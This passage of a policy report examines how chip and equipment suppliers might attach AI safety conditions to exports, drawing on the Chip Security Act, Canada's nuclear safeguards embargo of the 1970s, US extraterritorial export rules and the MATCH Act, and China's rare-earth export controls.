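Congress has since taken up a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. The bill's original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) also presented tracking as a benefit to buyers, because better checks might allow larger shipments with fewer formalities, which makes the bill a little like a supply condition with a reward.

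The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Senate leaders then prepared to add it to the annual defence bill, as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

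Huizenga's June text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for AI data centre chips sent abroad. The original bill allowed only 180 days, Rehman notes. Companies could comply through periodic inspections, declarations by a trusted operator, location checks based on signal delay, or another method the department accepts. The June text also says that it does not direct the department to require remote shut-off, automatic disabling by location or physical changes to the chips. This addresses much of the security objection to the 2025 version. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

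For a country that wants to influence American AI developers, the most important limit is that the June text exempts chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing takes place. The reports would also go to Washington. Taiwan would need its own licence terms and Nvidia's cooperation to collect the same information about a data centre in Texas. The technology would work there as well as it does in Malaysia, but the US government could forbid Nvidia to share the results.

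## Nuclear suppliers that required safeguards from their customers

Since the 1970s, countries that export uranium and reactors have required many of their customers to promise not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. This is the closest precedent for attaching AI safety conditions to chips, especially because Canada, a middle power, stopped supplying its allies until they agreed to stricter terms.

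Safeguards are inspection and accounting measures that check whether a customer uses supplied nuclear goods only as promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out most of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers.

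### Canada's embargo on Europe and Japan

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied (Khazaeli 2018, *Atomic Middle Power*). India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. In December 1974 Canada announced terms that closed this loophole by ruling out explosions of any kind. *Profit and Proliferation* (Moloney 2014) reports that safeguards now had to cover Canadian reactors for their whole working life, Canadian uranium, and any plutonium that came from either. Customers also needed Canada's consent before enriching its uranium to high levels or reprocessing the spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium.

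Two years later, Canada extended its demands to goods it had not supplied. It would sign new contracts only with non-nuclear-weapon states that had ratified the NPT or accepted safeguards on their entire nuclear programme. The foreign minister, Don Jamieson, told parliament that Canada was willing to accept the commercial consequences of being ahead of other suppliers, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977). He had asked those suppliers to adopt the same rule, but they had not agreed.

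Existing customers still had to accept the 1974 terms. Finland agreed to prior consent in a 1976 treaty (Government of Canada, 1976), but the European Community and Japan held out through two years of talks. Canada stopped shipping uranium to both around the start of 1977. By February, West Germany was reportedly in difficulty and France was the main obstacle to a settlement, according to *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (Papers Past).

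Japan objected partly because American plants enriched much of its Canadian uranium, so both Canada and the United States claimed control over the same fuel. The Japanese complained that the two sets of rules were difficult and sometimes impossible to reconcile, according to the Reuters report *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (*Press*, New Zealand, 1977). In November 1977 Canada and the United States signed an interim agreement that gave Canada control over uranium the Americans resold to third countries, but some double controls remained. Japan then accepted Canada's terms. Their August 1978 protocol required Canada's written consent for transfers to other countries and restricted reprocessing, according to "The World and Japan" Database (1983).

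The European Community got better terms from Canada. In letters exchanged on 16 January 1978, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978), it promised not to use Canadian material for weapons, other military purposes or any nuclear explosive. The IAEA and Euratom, the Community's nuclear body, would check compliance. But Canada gave up its veto over reprocessing, and the Community only had to notify and consult it beforehand. Until France had an inspection agreement with the IAEA, it could enrich or reprocess Canadian uranium for other countries but could not keep the uranium for its own use. Canada also limited shipments broadly to the Community's current needs, which made it harder for the Europeans to stockpile uranium before the next negotiation.

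The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Canada's Uranium Abroad* reports that many people saw the final agreement in 1980 as a capitulation, because Canada also gave up case-by-case consultation. The Coalition campaigns against nuclear power, but the 1978 letters support part of its criticism. Canada had won promises of peaceful use and inspection from much larger economies, but failed to win control over what the Europeans did with the plutonium.

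### What the policy cost Canada

The embargo probably delayed most of the affected uranium sales rather than ending them, because the customers' reactors still needed fuel. Canada was exporting 5,000 to 7,000 tons of uranium concentrate a year, according to *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (Llylander, 1977), a study for the US General Accounting Office.

The stricter terms may have done more harm to reactor exports. Moloney finds that Canada sold only a third as many reactors in 1975–79 as in 1971–74, but reactor orders were also falling elsewhere. She also counts as a loss a C$150 million contract with Argentina that she says collapsed in 1976, which is doubtful because Llylander lists Argentina among the countries that had bought Canadian reactors. A clearer loss came in 1979, when Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one.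 West Germany required safeguards only on what it supplied, while Canada wanted them on Argentina's whole programme.

### American fuel for Tarapur

The United States adopted similar terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. The Act required most nuclear customers to accept safeguards on their whole programme from 1980 as a condition of export, and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements. The European Community had about a month to agree to talks or face a uranium embargo, according to Papers Past's *Confidence on supply of uranium*. It agreed to talk that summer, but US presidents exempted it from the new consent terms every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

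India was a harder case because cutting off its supply could have ended safeguards that were already in place. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. Those reactors were under safeguards, but India refused inspection of its other plants. India argued that the new law broke the old contract, and that if deliveries stopped it would be free to reprocess the spent fuel and end the inspections at Tarapur.

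In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to license two fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant. President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. In 1982 the United States and India settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel under the existing safeguards. France did so until 1993, and China and Russia supplied the plant later. India never accepted safeguards on its whole nuclear programme.

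### Australia's uranium terms

Australia set its conditions in May 1977, before it had become a major exporter. Non-nuclear-weapon states had to join the NPT to buy its uranium, and customers needed Australia's consent to reprocess it, enrich it to high levels or pass it on. The foreign minister, Andrew Peacock, argued that other countries would listen to Australia on safeguards only if it was a reliable supplier. Moloney accepts this argument but concludes that Australia restricted its exports too much to gain the market share it needed for leverage.

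Australia got customers to sign these terms, but had much less success when it tried to change a nuclear power's behaviour. In 1983 it stopped selling uranium to France over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. France had other suppliers and continued testing. Australia lifted the ban in 1986, ten years before the last French test.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the exemption for India

The main suppliers had begun meeting after India's test and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In April 1977 Canada proposed making their guidelines binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall", according to *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file. The others refused. The guidelines published in 1978 were voluntary and required safeguards only on the goods supplied, so a customer could keep a separate weapons programme.

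In 1992 the group agreed to require safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activity, more than 15 years after Canada had adopted the rule alone. The end of the Cold War helped, as did the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was an NPT member and had accepted safeguards on its whole programme, but inspectors had concentrated on the material it declared. The new rule made suppliers' requirements more consistent but did not solve the problem of hidden facilities.

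Then, in September 2008, the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with it. India promised to continue its moratorium on testing and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, but kept its weapons and the other reactors outside them. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, any one of which could have blocked the decision, resisted but gave way under American pressure. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Critics replied that the exemption rewarded India for staying outside the NPT, and Pakistan soon asked for similar treatment. In 2012, as Khazaeli describes, Canada concluded a deal to sell uranium to India, and Australia followed in 2014.

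### Why some customers accepted the terms

Canada's allies most readily accepted requirements they had largely agreed to already. Japan had ratified the NPT in 1976, and the IAEA's inspection agreement with the Community's seven non-nuclear-weapon states took effect in February 1977. In December 1977, Canada, Japan and the IAEA agreed to suspend an older set of inspections while the NPT ones applied, according to "The World and Japan" Database (1977). The customers therefore had to do little new to meet this part of the condition. Agreeing to get Canada's consent before reprocessing would have been a bigger concession, because they wanted to use the plutonium as fuel.

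South Korea is better evidence that a supplier can change a country's policy. It ratified the NPT in April 1975, while it was buying a reactor from Canada, which insisted on ratification. But the United States, whose troops South Korea depended on, was also pressing it to ratify, so the decision can't be credited to Canada alone.

Customers could resist more easily when another supplier would accept weaker terms. According to Llylander, the American share of reactor export orders fell from 85% in the years up to 1972 to 42% over the next three years. Canada had supplied about a quarter of the world's uranium over the previous two decades, but its embargo still hurt because uranium was scarce in 1977 and prices had risen several-fold since 1973. A supplier may therefore not need a near-monopoly to impose conditions if its rivals have no spare capacity. Taiwan and the Netherlands have much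 larger shares of their markets than Canada had, and their customers are also short of supply.

### How far the comparison applies to chips

Chips are easier to count than uranium. Enrichment plants mix uranium from several mines, so Canada and Australia have to track equivalent quantities on paper, while each chip remains identifiable. Nuclear inspectors also look for very small losses. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and Moloney estimates that a reactor running on natural uranium can produce 400–600 kg a year. If a reactor produced 500 kg a year, diverting less than 2% of that would be enough for a bomb.

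The use of chips is harder to check than the use of reactor fuel. To make a bomb from reactor fuel, a country has to send the fuel through a reprocessing plant, which inspectors can watch. An AI developer can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips, so inspectors have no equivalent plant to watch.

Thousands of companies use AI chips, but a holder could limit its terms to those with enough for frontier training, so the number of civilian buyers is a smaller problem than it seems. The greater difficulty is that Canada's terms bound governments, which were responsible for the companies that bought the fuel. An agreement with Washington also extended Canada's terms to uranium resold by American firms. A holder that wants to bind American AI developers against Washington's wishes would have to rely on contracts. Japan's problem with double controls might also recur, since one processor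 could carry separate Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean conditions.

Nuclear suppliers benefited from repeat deliveries because reactors use up their fuel. A typical light-water reactor replaces about a third of its fuel every 12 to 18 months and would eventually have to shut down without new supplies. AI developers also want constant deliveries of chips, but a developer that lost them would stop growing and still be able to operate.

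The pace of AI makes the Canadian example less encouraging. Canada took about three years to get from its new terms to an interim agreement with Europe. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year, it will grow about sixteenfold in three years. Nuclear suppliers could also rely on definitions that stayed useful for decades, such as the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium. A training limit set in FLOP would need regular revision, and each revision would give buyers another chance to object.

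The relative strength of supplier and customer matters most. Canada did press larger economies, but the United States shared Canada's aims and was preparing its own restrictions. Canada also exempted the nuclear powers from its demand for safeguards on a country's entire programme. AI safety terms would apply mainly to the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and far more ways to retaliate than the suppliers. The closest nuclear parallel is Canada's dealings with France, which already had nuclear weapons. Canada got France to accept inspection of Canadian uranium but not of the French weapons programme. Taiwan might similarly persuade the United States to allow checks on Taiwanese-made chips in commercial data centres but not in military or intelligence facilities.

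## US rules that reach foreign-made chips and machines

Makers of chips and chipmaking machines face double controls much like those Japan complained about over Canadian uranium. An ASML machine built in the Netherlands needs a Dutch export licence and may also need an American one, because the United States claims legal control over many foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Applying a national export rule to goods made and shipped outside that nation is called extraterritorial control. It gives the US government a say in where other countries' chips and machines may go, which affects what those countries can threaten or offer.

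### Two tests for a foreign product

The de minimis rule measures how much of a product is American. An exporter has to answer three questions:

1. Does the product contain American parts or software that would themselves need a US licence for this destination?
2. What share of the product's value do they make up?
3. Is that share above the threshold for this product and destination?

The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. For some goods the threshold is zero, so a single controlled part is enough for US rules to apply. Suppose a machine sells for €60 million and contains €12 million of controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so the maker could send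 the machine to China without a US licence but not to Iran. With a zero threshold, the maker would need a licence for China too.

The foreign direct product rule concerns how the product was made. It exists in several versions, but the exporter's questions are roughly the same for each:

1. Is the product, the main equipment in the factory that made it or, under some versions, a chip inside it based on specified US technology or software?
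2. Does the rule cover this type of product?
3. Does it cover the country, company or use the product is going to?
4. Does an exemption apply?

The exporter needs a US licence if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. The first question rules out very few advanced chips, because almost every fab uses American machines. The second and third questions matter more, and the table applies both to two products going to China: one of ASML's more accurate DUV immersion machines, and a wafer TSMC has made for a Chinese company, containing AI processors powerful enough to fall under US controls.

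| | ASML machine from the Netherlands | TSMC wafer from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled American content | Probably below 25% | Almost none |
| De minimis threshold | 25% | 25% |
| Caught by the de minimis rule? | Probably not | No |
| Made with US technology? | Yes, at least the chips inside it | Yes, the fab uses American machines |
| Product and destination covered? | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption? | Yes, for exports from the Netherlands | No |
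| US licence needed? | No, only a Dutch one | Yes |

The wafer contains hardly any American material, so the de minimis rule would never cover it. Washington needed a second rule to reach products like this, which are made partly with American machines. TSMC wouldn't need a US licence to send the same wafer to an American customer.

### The equipment rules of December 2024

The exemption in the table comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. One new version of the rule covers listed advanced equipment going to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Another covers a wider range of equipment going to particular Chinese companies and fabs. Both can apply to a foreign machine because of a chip inside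 it, and a modern lithography machine would be hard to build without such chips. The bureau also set the de minimis threshold at zero for covered machines that contain certain American chips.

The bureau exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Britain and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The US government broadly reserved the exemption for countries that had comparable controls or seemed likely to adopt them. A Korean toolmaker may therefore need US permission to supply an advanced Chinese fab when a Dutch competitor needs only Dutch permission.

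The exemption doesn't cover finished AI chips or HBM. Even if South Korea had been on the list, it would have needed US permission to sell HBM to China. The Netherlands and Japan therefore have more freedom over their exports to China than South Korea and Taiwan do, at least formally.

Even the Dutch exemption depends on agreeing with Washington. In 2023 the United States set a zero threshold for two of ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese fabs. The threshold doesn't apply if the exporting country controls the machines itself. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, describes how the Netherlands began to do so in September 2024, after long talks with Washington, and licensing moved to The Hague. The Dutch restrictions were close to those Washington wanted.

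### Forbidding a shipment and compelling one

Neither rule can make a company sell anything. A US export licence removes an American prohibition, but the exporter still has to obey its own country's law, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations state. The United States couldn't use an export rule to overturn a Dutch refusal to let ASML ship an EUV machine to Terafab, or to make TSMC deliver processors that Taiwan had stopped at the border. The Defense Production Act lets the president order companies in the United States to put certain contracts first, but that power doesn't extend to ASML's factory in Veldhoven.

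Washington has used its rules against China to stop shipments. In a dispute over safety conditions, it would instead want the machines or chips to arrive, and this is the main reason a holder could have leverage over American AI developers at all.

US rules could still weaken a Dutch threat by closing off ASML's other customers. In the earlier example of a broad refusal, the Netherlands cut off every customer outside China, and ASML kept its Chinese sales of about €8.9 billion a year. If the United States blocked those sales too, ASML would have almost no revenue. US rules would be less likely to weaken a narrow refusal aimed at Terafab, because Washington would have little reason to stop ASML from selling the machines it was denied to Nvidia's manufacturers instead.

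Closing the Chinese market would matter more if the Netherlands wanted safety commitments from Beijing. The Dutch government can threaten to withdraw service from Chinese fabs only while ASML is allowed to provide it. If Washington ended that service first, the Dutch would lose the threat and have little to offer in return for Beijing's cooperation.

### American parts, patents and software in ASML's machines

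The United States can also withhold parts that ASML needs. ASML makes important components of its DUV and EUV light sources in San Diego, at Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013. The US government controls exports from the factory even though ASML owns it. American-made parts remain under US export rules wherever they are, so the US government would have some authority over a spare part already stored in the Netherlands.

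The United States could attach its own condition to these parts, for example by allowing exports to ASML in Veldhoven only for machines that go to approved customers. This would come closer to compelling a sale than an outright ban. The Netherlands could still refuse to ship to Terafab, but ASML might then lack the light sources to build machines for anyone else.

Withholding the light sources would also hurt Intel, Micron and Nvidia, which all depend on EUV machines. A long interruption would cause the United States much the same harm it feared from the Dutch. Washington would therefore do better to threaten ASML's sales elsewhere than to stop production. Supplying an EUV machine to an American fab effectively requires the US and Dutch governments to cooperate, since neither country can build one alone and each can block the other.

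ASML's use of American research probably gives Washington less power than its use of American parts. EUV lithography grew partly out of work at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories in the 1990s, which Intel and other chipmakers helped pay for. The department let ASML take part in 1999 and license the results. This history supports the American claim that EUV is partly a US technology. But patents generally last 20 years from filing, so most of those from that work have expired. Revoking the old licence would do little unless the licence also covered later inventions or confidential know-how.

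ASML is more immediately vulnerable through its software and staff. The company and its suppliers use American design software, and US rules already restrict what American citizens may do for advanced Chinese fabs, even if they work for a foreign company. After the United States introduced that restriction in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule allowed. Washington could in principle extend such restrictions to other customers. As with the light source, though, a restriction broad enough to alarm the Dutch government might also disrupt American chipmaking.

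### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would make the Dutch exemption much less secure. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, objecting that Dutch and Japanese companies could sell and service equipment in China that American companies could not. Supporters can point to a real gap. According to amuse on X, a newsletter that opposes the Act, a congressional investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers raised their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

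Under the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the process would have four steps:

1. Within 60 days, US officials list the equipment and Chinese facilities that the controls should cover. The list must include all DUV immersion machines.
2. They ask allied suppliers to block sales of that equipment throughout China, and to refuse both exports and servicing for the listed facilities.
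3. After 150 days, they certify for each ally either that it has adopted equivalent controls, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm US national security.
4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself.

The department could do this directly or through the "essential components" of a machine. The direct route would cover machines that have any American content or contain a chip presumed to have been made using American technology. The indirect route would restrict what ASML could do with parts such as the San Diego light sources. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

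The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different version on 22 April, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The text of that version is in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
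| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing listed Chinese facilities | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the Senate version at the end of 2026, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. The House version would give allies until late August or late October.

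The Netherlands could avoid US control by adopting equivalent rules, but it would have little freedom to relax them later. Both versions of the bill would require the United States to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had materially weakened its restrictions. The House text would count a change in how the ally handled licence applications as such a weakening. The Dutch government could therefore still issue the licences, but it would lose much of its choice over which ones to grant.

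Both versions also define servicing broadly enough to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. At the midpoint of ASML's 2026 forecast, the lost revenue would be about €6.5 billion, more than half of what the company earns from service and upgrades worldwide. That seems too much for service alone, so the figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines that Chinese customers wouldn't buy without service. The usual estimate for lost service revenue alone is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+.

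### Dutch and Chinese opposition

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026, telling Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On a visit to Beijing a week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the government was focused on stopping the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

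The cabinet sent its own letter in early December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary, and objected to the principle that Washington could intervene in foreign companies. He declined to say whether his government would use ASML's position to pressure the United States but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. His response shows that the idea of using ASML as leverage had reached the highest level of Dutch politics. But he was defending Dutch control over exports, which is much easier to present as a national interest than a condition on AI safety.

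The Dutch argument could also be used against a safety condition. If the Netherlands maintains that one partner shouldn't control what another partner's companies do abroad, Washington can make the same objection when Dutch officials try to regulate how a Californian developer trains its models. The Netherlands could answer that it would be licensing its own exports, while the MATCH Act covers machines built outside the United States. That answer is reasonable for a condition on Terafab but much weaker for a clause that still applies after processors have been resold several times.

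China could punish ASML for obeying the Act. In 2026 it adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If the US ordered ASML to stop servicing a Chinese customer's machines, ASML might break Chinese law by complying or American law by refusing. A Dutch prohibition wouldn't necessarily remove this conflict, since Beijing could also treat Dutch rules adopted under American pressure as foreign sanctions.

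The EU could add to the conflict by using its Blocking Statute, which it adopted in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. It also lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The Commission would have to add the MATCH Act to the annex, and the European Parliament and member states could object.

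Experience suggests that the EU's blocking statute would not protect ASML very well. The EU extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued their access to American banks and customers more. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must consider whether enforcing the ban would cause a company disproportionate losses. ASML could argue this strongly because it needs American parts. The statute could forbid ASML to obey American rules, but it couldn't make a supplier in the United States ship a component. It might still help the EU in negotiations by showing that the Act would have political consequences.

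### The Act and the December 2026 defence bill

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act had not become law, and its supporters were still trying to get it into the annual defence bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, submitted the text as an amendment in June, and the House Rules Committee published it. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 while the Senate version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Zhang reports that in November three House committee chairmen called for the final bill to include the Act, and that the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead Senate sponsor, said it expected the Act to be included.

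Those statements show strong support but don't establish what the final text would contain. European officials expected the final vote before the holiday break and feared they would not be heard in time, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*, which summarises a Politico report. The White House had reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the Act to equipment for advanced chips. Jetten planned to raise the Act with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

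amuse on X objects that a fixed deadline would make it harder for Trump to bargain. Suppose the Dutch offered to stop servicing the most capable machines in several advanced Chinese fabs at once, in return for keeping their own licensing of older factories. Trump might prefer that to a wider ban that took longer to work, but the Act would let him accept it only if it had the same practical effect as US controls. Supporters can reply that the deadline makes the threat of American controls more credible. Both points are sound: a law that makes punishment more certain also makes it harder to offer the target a way out.

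The deadline may not be fully automatic. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said he would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the Act if it passed. Under the Senate version, a reluctant administration might try to delay certifying that diplomacy had failed. The House version leaves less room for delay, because the Commerce Department would have to act unless officials certified that every allied supplier had adopted the controls.

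### Whether allies would design out American parts

Critics of extraterritorial rules warn that foreign companies will replace American parts to escape them. Satellites are a precedent. After the United States began controlling commercial satellites as munitions in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them. Some turned out to contain such parts, and the company blamed its American suppliers. Congress let the government loosen the controls from 2013, partly because American satellite makers said they were losing business.

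ASML would find this harder. It could perhaps use more DUV light sources from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that competes with Cymer. No other company sells a light source that could replace the one in ASML's EUV machines, and a new design would need years of testing before chipmakers trusted it. The American role in EUV might grow. The US start-up xLight has finalised a $150 million federal award to demonstrate a laser that could supply light to as many as 16 machines, according to amuse on X.

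The form of the rule also affects how much a company gains by changing its design. With a 25% threshold, a maker can escape US control by cutting its controlled American content from 30% to 20%, but with a zero threshold, even a cut from 20% to 1% has no legal effect. The foreign direct product rule is harder still to escape, because the maker would also need chips produced without American technology. A stricter rule might therefore give companies less reason to remove a few American parts, unless they feared that the US government would cut off the supply of those parts.

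The easiest way for an ally to escape US control has been to adopt similar restrictions, as the Netherlands did in 2024. This works when the two governments want roughly the same thing, but it wouldn't help an ally that wanted to impose safety conditions on American developers, since agreeing with the US government would mean giving up those conditions. Such an ally would have good reason to reduce its dependence on American parts first, but the Netherlands could hardly do this for EUV machines before 2030.

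## China's control of critical minerals as counter-leverage

China has also begun to claim control over goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of 17 metals that chipmakers and their equipment suppliers depend on. A country that withholds machines from China therefore has to consider what materials China might withhold in return. This risk adds to R, the expected retaliation, in the earlier calculation of when a holder carries out its threat.

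### Where the minerals enter chipmaking

Fabs make AI processors mainly from silicon, so gallium and germanium matter more for the equipment around the processors. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride suit lasers, radio equipment and power supplies, and data centres use gallium arsenide lasers to send data over short optical cables. Integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium use, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. Germanium goes mostly into optical fibre and infrared lenses, though some fabs use a germanium gas, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Antimony matters least for chips, since Americans use most of it in flame retardants, lead alloys and ammunition.

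Rare earths are much more important for chipmaking machines. Lithography machines use rare earth magnets in the motors and magnetic levitation systems that position parts to within nanometres, according to TrendForce. These magnets are mostly neodymium and iron, with some dysprosium or terbium to keep them magnetic at high temperatures. Etching machines need yttrium oxide coatings to protect their parts from plasma. Those parts wear out, so a long yttrium shortage could affect working fabs as well as new machines. Fabs also polish wafers with cerium oxide, but China has not restricted cerium or neodymium.

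China's share of refining is generally larger than its share of mining.

| | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By-product, mainly of aluminium ore | 99% of primary production |
| Germanium | By-product of zinc ore and coal | More than 75% of capacity |
| Antimony | 36% | No reliable figure |
| Magnet rare earths | About 60% | 91% |

The germanium figure comes from Business Standard (2025) and the antimony figure from Klochko's *Antimony* (2026). The rare earth figures are for 2024 and come from the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), which also puts China's share of the strongest magnets at 94%.

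Refining gives China more leverage than mining because a new mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence if its ore still goes to China. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that separating rare earths can take hundreds of chemical stages. In its July 2026 outlook, the IEA estimated that refineries outside the dominant supplier cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. But China also depends on Myanmar for much of its heavy rare earth ore.

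### From export licences to foreign-made goods

China tightened its controls in stages.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, whatever the destination |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of all three to the United States |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them |
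| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and licences for some foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the American ban and the October rules |

Several of these steps followed foreign restrictions on chips. China announced the first licences in July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its order on chipmaking equipment. The December 2024 ban came a day after the United States extended its controls to HBM and more equipment.

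The October 2025 rules copied American ones closely. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes them as China's first extraterritorial controls on foreign-made rare earth goods. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they had their own de minimis rule, with a threshold of 0.1% of the product's value. The usual American threshold is 25%. Under the Chinese rule, a Japanese company that made a €1,000 magnet containing €2 of Chinese dysprosium would need a licence from Beijing to sell it to ASML, because the Chinese share is 0.2%.

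A second test, which worked like the foreign direct product rule, covered listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. The rules, set out in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Notice 2025 61* (2025), also barred most exports to foreign military users and to companies at least 50% owned by a firm on China's control lists. The United States had adopted a similar 50% rule ten days earlier.

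According to The Japan Times (2025), Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the rare earths were for chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory, the machines that make them, or AI research with possible military uses. China was thus ready to make supply depend partly on what a buyer did with AI. But its concern was military use, and the rules did not require developers to test their models for safety.

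The ministry defended such controls on dual-use goods as normal international practice, according to the metals information company SMM (2025). ASML lobbied the Dutch and American governments for help in response to the rules, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *The world's chip supply chain is bracing for fallout*. Nobody knows how well China could have enforced the rules for foreign-made goods, because it suspended them before they were due to start on 1 December 2025.

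### The trade truce

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China then suspended its October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for about a year, and the United States suspended its 50% rule for about the same period. China kept its ordinary licensing of gallium, germanium and antimony, its ban on supplying the US military, and the rare earth licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025. Sanderson expects the April requirements to stay whatever the two governments agree on trade, because they let Beijing decide which uses count as military.

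The remaining suspensions are due to end in January 2027, according to official announcements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In November, China formally extended its pause on the October rare earth rules, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. China's Ministry of Commerce had set a separate end date, 27 November 2026, for its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025). On 24 November the ministry extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

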